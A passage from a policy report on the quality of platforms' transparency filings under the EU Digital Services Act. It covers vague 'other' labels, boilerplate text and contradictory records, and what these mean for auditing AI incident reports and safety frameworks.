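Other old faults remained. Facebook and Instagram still marked no decision as fully automated, and Pinterest labelled the content type of every statement "other". X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, then took a median of 31 days to submit its statements. Its periodic report, however, was among the best of the eight, which led the researchers to suspect that separate teams prepare the two records.

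The templates did not guarantee machine-readable answers either. YouTube was supposed to enter its number of users in each country, but it entered a link to a PDF. The PDF listed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of about 18 million people. The researchers could not account for that figure even after counting businesses and foreign tourists.

### Why valid records can be uninformative

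In both systems filers choose the labels, and the safest choice for them is usually the vaguest label or one that only they use. When a company invents its own XBRL tag, the label is too specific for readers to compare the figure with other companies' figures. A platform can label a moderation decision "other violation", which is too general for readers to interpret. Both filings meet the formal requirement without stating anything false.

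Trujillo and colleagues recommended in their first audit that the Commission make the keywords compulsory. That would probably help, because keywords come from a fixed list. But a platform can still choose "other" every time, as YouTube did, or fill a compulsory text field with a standard paragraph, as Google Shopping did. A regulator would also need someone to count how often each filer chooses "other", and would have to ask for an explanation when the share is high.

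Outsiders counted the statements, and they needed the whole file to do it. A user who receives the sentence "This content was determined to violate terms of use" cannot know that Instagram sends it to everyone. The pattern appears only when someone counts millions of statements. Trujillo and colleagues used the light files in their first audit, which leave out the free text, so they could not have found the standard paragraphs that Kaushal's team found in the full files.

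Checking the data also required a second source. X claimed in every statement that it used no automation, and the database accepted this because it was a permitted value. Only X's own report contradicted it. Regulators could make such checks possible by requiring AI developers to give the same fact, such as the number of incidents involving a model, in two records prepared for different purposes. Under the US state laws, one of those records would be closed to the public.

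California's incident form has a field for the reasons an event qualifies as an incident. A developer could paste the statutory definition into that field every time, much as Facebook cited the same section of its terms of service in every statement Kaushal's team examined. State officials might notice the repetition, but a researcher with only the annual totals would not.

### The same law's risk assessments

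The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. They publish these assessments as long documents on their own websites, together with reports by outside auditors. The first public set appeared in late 2024. Tremau, a company that helps platforms comply with the law, keeps a private index of them.

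These documents resemble AI developers' safety frameworks and system cards much more than the statements of reasons do, and checking them takes the same kind of work. Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* describes how several American companies changed their framing of hate speech, misinformation and diversity in their 2025 assessments while formally complying with EU law. Finding such a change requires reading two years of reports side by side, as Zhu did with the AI frameworks.

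As with system cards, a schema could supplement the prose but not replace it. For example, it could list the risks covered and the measures adopted for each. The database can show that a platform removed a million self-harm posts, but not why the platform believes its recommendation system is safe for teenagers.
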